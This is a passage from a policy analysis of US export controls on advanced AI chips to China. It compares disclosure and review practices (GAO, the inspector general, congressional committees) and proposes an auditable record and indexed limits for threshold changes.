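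If BIS had published the H200 approvals this way, the public would have learned how many licenses it issued for China and what they were worth, but not which companies could buy the chips. People would still have known within months that BIS was approving large sales.

Members of Parliament have used the British data to question ministers. For about 25 years, four House of Commons committees examined export licenses jointly. In July 2013 they reported that more than 3,000 current licenses, worth £12.3 billion, were for countries on the Foreign Office's list of human rights concerns. In January 2012 the government had issued licenses for chemicals that Syria could have used to make sarin. It revoked them and said that no chemicals had left Britain under them. In September 2013, after questions about these licenses, the business secretary disclosed five earlier ones to the committees.

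The committees could not block a license, and they had less success in changing policy. In 2016 they disagreed about arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Two of them called for a suspension, but the government continued the sales. It stopped issuing new licenses only in June 2019, when the Court of Appeal ruled that it had unlawfully failed to assess whether earlier Saudi airstrikes had broken humanitarian law. The government made that assessment and resumed licensing in July 2020. In the United States, ECRA would block most such lawsuits. The committees' joint arrangement ended in 2024, and the Business and Trade Committee took over the work.

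### Why licenses are harder to publish

Companies that requested tariff exclusions were usually American businesses that wanted metal for their own products. An export license names a foreign customer, and competitors can infer from the quantity how large a data center that customer is building. A refusal may also reveal that US intelligence has connected the buyer to a military program. Even the date could help a smuggler work out which of several front companies officials had noticed.

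Tariff exclusions and export controls both involve trade secrets, though to different degrees. Objectors claimed confidential business information in 66 of the 115 metals cases that the Office of Inspector General tested. Commerce let companies submit such information privately. It required a public summary in rebuttals and replies but not in the original objection, so a company seeking an exclusion might have to answer a claim without knowing what supported it.

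Publishing requests before a decision was especially useful for metals because American producers had a commercial reason to object and knew what their plants could make. There is no obvious equivalent objector when a Chinese cloud company applies for H200s. AMD could object to Nvidia's sales but might want the same license itself, and outside researchers rarely know who will use the chips. If old licenses were published, researchers could still compare them with later evidence about the buyers, but the chips would already be in China. A mistaken tariff exclusion, by contrast, usually expired within a year.

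## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an auditable change would require

An outsider can put the same four questions to every case.

| Case | Limit public? | Reason for the figure? | Exception record? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2006 | Yes | Partial | Confidential licenses | By GAO |
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | Yes | No | Notices to BIS, unpublished | Chip status only |
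| H20 letters and reversal, 2025 | No, only through press reports | No | Sales totals in company filings | No |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Yes | No | 54 applications, released by a committee chair | Chip status only |
| Diffusion Rule quotas, 2025 | Yes | Partial | None, because BIS never enforced the quotas | No |
| Remote-access limit, November 2026 | Yes, but lawyers disagree on whose use counts | No | Reports to BIS, unpublished | No |
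| Model entry 4E091, 2025 | Yes | Yes, without test results | None, because BIS never enforced the entry | Rough estimates |
| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | No number | No | An annex of approved users | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate text of April 2026 | Yes | No | Notices to two committees | Chip status only |
| Tariff exclusions, from 2018 | Criteria public | Often missing for decisions | Published requests and decisions | Yes |

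Most of the limits were public, but only 4E091 came with anything close to a full explanation of its figure. Outsiders could study large numbers of exceptions only in the tariff program.

### Products and limits

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the limits, and the government has set limits to fit products about as often. The 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002 matched a server with 32 Itanium processors, the 2025 allowance for small buyers matched 1,700 H100s, and the January 2026 limits fit AMD's MI325X.

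Export limits and chip designs influenced each other. Nvidia made the A800 in response to limits set close to the A100's specifications. It later built the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, and in 2025 the government used the H20 as its benchmark for new restrictions.

Among the restrictions, those imposed by private letter left the thinnest record, and the two main loosenings of 2025 left little more. BIS resumed H20 licensing without publishing a change in its review policy, and it announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Guidance can also include provisions outside its apparent subject. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, BIS also let companies that had bought controlled hardware without a license keep using it until further notice, as FDD (2026) notes.

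Critics could be more precise when the government had published its reasons for a threshold. GAO could test the Bush administration's 2002 server forecast by contacting the companies it named. BIS made no comparable claim for its 12 million TPP limit, so WilmerHale could only call the number low. Critics of the January 2026 rule mostly argued about whether to sell the H200 at all, since BIS had offered no testable argument for the rule's 21,000 threshold. But greater precision didn't give critics more influence, and the supercomputer limit stayed at 190,000 after GAO's review.

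### A minimum record

BIS could make threshold changes auditable by completing a short form with eight entries for every change, including those made by letter or reinterpretation. The table shows the entries for the January 2026 rule.

| Entry | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | Presumption of denial before; case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s after | Nothing |
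| Metric and test method | Definitions of both measures; testing by a US laboratory | Sample sizes and test results |
| Products that change status | The H200 and MI325X, as examples | A full list |
| Reason | General aims of the policy | A reason for either number |
| Foreign availability | Nothing | An estimate of what Chinese factories could supply |
| Dissent among agencies | Nothing | The views of Defense, State and Energy |
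| Outside contacts | Nothing | Meetings with, and requests from, Nvidia, AMD and others |
| Expiry or review date | No date in the rule | A date or an event that would prompt a review |

An outsider can complete the first entry and most of the second and third. The list of products takes some work, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "less advanced chips" in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* without naming them. According to data sheets, the H100, H800, A100 and A800 fall below both limits, though the volume limit would exclude the H800 and A800 in practice. BIS could settle such questions by publishing a list of the chips it means.

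Officials' public remarks were no more specific than the rule. President Trump said the policy would "support American jobs", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said controls should evolve with technology. A January 2026 letter posted by the Office of Representative Amo asked what analysis was behind the decision and requested an answer within the month. The rule had no comment period, so the public had no formal way to ask.

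An entry on foreign availability would have helped the debate most. FDD (2026) calls the H200 "far more advanced than any competing Chinese component". SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 12,480, and has a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second. On those figures, the H200 has 27 percent more TPP and 50 percent more bandwidth. The larger differences may be in how many chips Huawei can make and how reliably they work. An official assessment would have to address each of these separately.

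The record should give each agency's reason in a sentence or two, as well as its vote. In June 2025 GAO reported that officials at reviewing agencies had sometimes recommended denying a license in order to start the dispute process, because that was how they could get full information about the application. A count of recommended denials would therefore overstate real disagreement.

A ninth entry listing other rules that depend on the threshold would be useful. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the import tariff on these chips uses the same performance thresholds as the January rule, so anyone who changes one set has to decide whether to change the other.

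Abandoning the Diffusion Rule may have caused a worse problem of this kind. Another January 2025 rule required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needed a license unless they had checked the customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) that this rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, she wrote, factories could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Huawei had used an intermediary to order potentially millions of chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If Warren is right, officials opened this gap by accident, and they might have foreseen it if they had listed the rules that depended on the Diffusion Rule.

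Officials already have to explain published rules to two committees, so the form would add little work for those. It would add more work for letters, which officials don't have to explain to the committees.

### Who could review it

Six kinds of reviewer could check a completed record, though one of them doesn't exist yet.

| Reviewer | Access | Powers | Work on recent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
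| GAO | License records and agency staff | Publishes findings and recommendations | Reports on the chip rules and on licensing; a 2026 decision on the Diffusion Rule |
| Commerce inspector general | Commerce's files and staff | Recommends changes and investigates misconduct | Two 2026 audits of enforcement |
| Congressional committees | Anything the chair or senior minority member requests | Can release records, hold hearings and write laws | Release of the H200 records |
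| Courts | Evidence in a case before them | Can block an order or a penalty | A customer's suit over the Anthropic letter |
| BIS's technical advisory committees | What BIS shares in closed sessions | Advise BIS | Helped simplify 3A090 in 2023 |
| Outside technical panel | None without a new law | Whatever the law gives it | None |

#### GAO

GAO's June 2025 report is about how the agencies work together on licenses. The Defense Department identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the agencies had agreed on in the dispute process. BIS said it had removed conditions from five because they repeated the exporter's own assurances or didn't apply to the sale, and that it had eventually imposed conditions on the other two. The explanation may be right, but Defense officials, who had helped write the licenses, found the changes only when they looked up old licenses as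 precedents. An outsider would have little chance of finding such changes. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other agencies before making them.

GAO has also found a limit on changes made without a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for canceling it. ECRA's list of exemptions doesn't include this act. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the May 2025 press release on the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted. Commerce had argued that the release only described how it would use its enforcement discretion, but GAO answered that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation changes companies' rights and obligations. The law firm Pillsbury took the decision to mean that the Diffusion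 Rule was still legally in effect.

Senator Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Brannon and Carey (2024), in *The Congressional Review Act*, explain that Congress has treated such printing as a substitute for the agency's own submission, which opens the fast procedure. Canceling the policy would still have required the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The decision came a year after the press release, and Commerce didn't send its legal views until January 2026.

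The act exempts rules addressed to an identified entity and based on its circumstances. That description fits the letter to Anthropic, but it fits the H20 letters less well if the government gave several chipmakers the same numerical limits, as press reports suggest. A member of Congress could ask GAO whether a limit sent separately to each large manufacturer is a general rule.

#### The inspector general

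The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined what happens after BIS approves a sale. It looked at post-shipment verifications, which are visits to confirm that a buyer still has an item and is using it as intended. In fiscal years 2020 through 2024, BIS selected 642 of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 14,500. The total includes ordinary goods that don't need checking.

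The auditors' findings about the selected exports are more worrying. BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, and in 23 of these no visit had taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS had failed to add the Chinese parties to its watch list. Its managers learned of the overdue cases from the auditors, partly because the case software couldn't send reminders. The conditions that the January 2026 rule places on buyers also depend on BIS's ability to follow up.

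A companion audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), dealt with Russia and Belarus and found that BIS had not set detailed procedures for its end-use checks. Neither audit covered whether a threshold was at the right level. The office had earlier found BIS's license approval process adequate for reducing the risk of inappropriate approvals for China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

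An inspector general can trace a decision only through the department's own files. In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the acting inspector general to investigate press reports that financial conflicts of interest had influenced President Trump's decision to approve 500,000 advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates. This influence is only alleged, and an audit of Commerce might not settle the question because much of the evidence would be held by the White House or private companies.

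#### Committees, courts and engineers

Congressional committees have the best access but can rarely use what they learn in public. By March 2026 Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks had read the first H200 license. They warned that it endangered national security but gave no details because of disclosure restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). The public could not judge the warning until a Republican chairman released the records eight months later. Committees also choose their subjects for political reasons, which helps them find scandals but makes them poorly suited to reviewing every change.

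Courts can make the government defend its position, but ECRA keeps most challenges to a threshold out of court. BIS's advisory committees have the engineers, but their members include companies that the limits affect, so the committees can't be the only check.

Commerce may lack enough engineers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in June 2025 that the department needed a "greater level of technical staff" to design and monitor export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). An outside panel could give the reviewers some of that expertise. Its members would need security clearances and could have no financial stake in chip sales. They could measure chips close to a limit and estimate how much performance a designer must give up to get below it. GAO would be a sensible host for the panel because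 it already has the right to see the records and doesn't answer to the department that grants the licenses.

### Fixed, scheduled and indexed limits

The last entry in the minimum record, a review date, matters because chips improve quickly. There are three ways to keep a limit up to date.

| Type | What moves it | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A new decision by officials | Yes | It becomes outdated |
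| Scheduled | A set rate or date | Yes | It ignores events |
| Indexed | A measured quantity, such as Chinese production | Only if the measurement is public | People can influence the measurement |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The act allows updates to this fixed threshold but gives no formula for them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate at which it grows tenfold in 20 months. The act also relies on developers' own figures, because no regulator has an independent way to verify them.

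A schedule would be the easiest of the three to audit. Suppose BIS had raised its 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP in step with leading chips, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found double in speed every 1.43 years. The limit would have reached about 13,700 by January 2026 and passed the H200's 15,832 that May. Companies could have planned around those dates, and lobbyists could have changed them only through a visible amendment. But the schedule would have freed the H200 from licensing regardless of what China could make or do with it. Officials who want the American lead to grow, as the Biden administration did, would not want this schedule.

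A milder version would have each change expire after, say, two years unless BIS renewed it with a new record. If the whole control expired, buyers would wait for the expiry date, and an administration could end a control by doing nothing. If only the latest change expired, the older limit would return. The H200, for example, would go back to a presumption of denial, and BIS would have to make a public case for continuing the sales. A restriction made by letter could expire after 180 days, which would give officials time to write a rule.

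*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise limits on training compute. The paper recognizes that the panel would still need a method for choosing each new limit, and proposes adjusting the limit when developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. The moving limit in 4E091 used a similar idea.

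### Tying the limit to Chinese production

For chips, the most developed proposal is the rolling technical threshold that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, sent to Commerce in August 2025. The United States would sell China only chips marginally better than the best China could make at a "commercially relevant scale". Officials would compare chips on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and would reset the limit using a yearly intelligence assessment. A separate cap would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of the American total.

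Moolenaar later put the idea into a bill, the SCALE Act. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, the bill would set the limit at 110 percent of the performance an adversary can produce at scale and require the government to publish its measurements of Chinese hardware. This requirement is the bill's most useful feature for an auditor.

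MeriTalk reported that companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than China's, which would mean 210 percent of their performance. The bill's formula sets the limit at 110 percent. With the 910C as the base, the bill's limit would be 13,728 TPP, which excludes the H200. MeriTalk's wording would raise it to 26,208, which allows both the H200 and the MI325X.

The choice of metric makes as much difference:

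| | Ascend 910C (estimated) | 110 percent of it | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,480 | 13,728 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 3,520 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The H20 is far below the limit on TPP but above it on memory bandwidth. In August 2025 the committee said that the H20 outperformed anything China mass-produced, which is true of only some properties. The SCALE Act summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China* lists memory capacity, but not bandwidth, among the key indicators. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the 910C reportedly has 128, so the H20 would pass on that measure. The summary gives these indicators only as examples, but a final law would have to specify which measures count.

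#### How the limit would move

Suppose officials count a Chinese chip once factories make 100,000 of it a year. In the first year they make 300,000 of an older chip with half the 910C's TPP, and 90,000 910Cs. Only the older chip counts, so the limit is 1.1 times its TPP of 6,240, or 6,864. In the second year they make 100,000 910Cs, and the limit doubles to 13,728. In the third they make 100,000 of a new chip with a TPP of 15,000. The limit rises to 16,500 and the H200 becomes legal to export.

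An extra 10,000 chips doubled the limit in the second year, so a small error in the estimate could also double it. The letter would allow an assessment made with medium confidence, which may not be enough to distinguish 90,000 chips from 100,000. A limit based on a production-weighted average would change more gradually, from about 8,450 in the first year to about 8,580 in the second if production of the older chip stayed at 300,000.

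Several groups would have reason to influence the index. The Chinese government could subsidize a short production run to raise the limit if it wanted better American chips, or conceal production to keep American chips out and protect its own manufacturers. Huawei could overstate a chip's speed, since TPP figures usually come from the maker's claims. American chipmakers would benefit from high estimates of Chinese output, and an administration that wanted sales could choose the highest estimate available.

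Smuggling could also move the limit. If officials counted every chip Huawei sold, the chips it obtained from TSMC through an intermediary would raise the limit, and evading the controls would give Chinese companies legal access to better American chips. The index should therefore count only processors made in Chinese factories. Independent engineers could catch false claims about speed by buying and testing Chinese chips. Production volumes are harder to verify, so the government should publish a range and state which end it used to set the limit.

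The letter doesn't calculate the cap on total computing power in TPP, but it does give chip counts. It says that Huawei could make up to 200,000 chips in 2025 and that American companies were deploying about 14 million. If every chip counted equally, a 10 percent cap would be 1.4 million chips, which leaves room for 1.2 million imports after subtracting Huawei's 200,000. That is more than the 879,868 chips that BIS approved in early 2026. A calculation in TPP could give a very different answer. The letter's source for the 14 million is an analysis of the Diffusion Rule that the footnote dates to July 2024, six months before the rule existed. Someone would have to check that number before basing a limit on it.

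### Objections to disclosure

#### Speed

GAO reports that Commerce made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the comment period ended, to prevent stockpiling. The minimum record wouldn't stop BIS from acting that fast, because BIS could publish the limit immediately and the rest of the record 30 days later. When BIS loosens a limit, it should publish the whole record before the change takes effect.

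Paperwork is a more serious concern. BIS processed 37,943 license applications in 2023, 53 percent more than in 2013, while the office that handles them grew from 217 positions in fiscal 2013 to 218 in fiscal 2024. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that exporters already complain of longer waits and less information about their applications. A detailed public record for every license would make these problems worse, but a record for each threshold change would add little work because BIS makes only a few such changes a year.

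#### Commercial confidentiality

Published totals usually conceal each company's figures, but they do so poorly in a market with two sellers. If BIS had published only that it approved 879,868 chips, AMD could have subtracted its own and learned how many were Nvidia's. Publishing the total TPP approved for each country would have the same weakness.

Delayed publication works better here because a buyer's plans lose most of their commercial value within a year or so, and Nvidia already tells investors about its licensed sales to China each quarter. BIS could publish totals after six months and individual licenses after a year or two. Nobody outside the government could object until the chips had arrived, but confidential notice to the committees before approval, as the AI OVERWATCH Act proposes, would cover that period.

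#### Secrecy

Some entries would reveal intelligence and could reasonably go in a classified annex. An estimate of Chinese production, for example, might expose a source inside a factory, and a description of a military use might reveal to China what the United States knows. The inspector general's audit of checks in China shows how a record can be split into public and withheld parts. At BIS's request, the inspector general's office removed sensitive enforcement details, such as what some of the unchecked items were, but the public version still gives the number of missed visits and the total value of the goods, $1.75 million.

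A classified annex could also hide the fact that no reason was given. In 2002 the administration's justification left out most of the information on military uses that Congress had requested, and the omission would have been harder to criticize if the justification had been classified. GAO should therefore state publicly whether the annex exists and addresses each required entry, without revealing its contents.

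Confidential documents can still be exposed. FedScoop reports that the inspector general found misconfigured security controls on BIS's export control networks and mishandled credentials, including classified ones. Collecting more sensitive material for a record gives BIS more to protect.

#### Help for evaders

A chip designer could learn from a published reason which properties officials consider harmless. If BIS had explained in 2022 why it tested link speed, Nvidia might have learned how much it could slow a chip's links without losing customers. But Nvidia designed the A800 without that explanation, because its engineers already knew how their chips performed.

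Secrecy about the H20 limits was even less useful against redesign, because the companies told about the limits were the ones most able to design around them. The objection is much stronger for enforcement, because a smuggler would benefit from knowing which warning signs lead to an inspection or which buyers BIS has stopped checking. The minimum record doesn't require that information.
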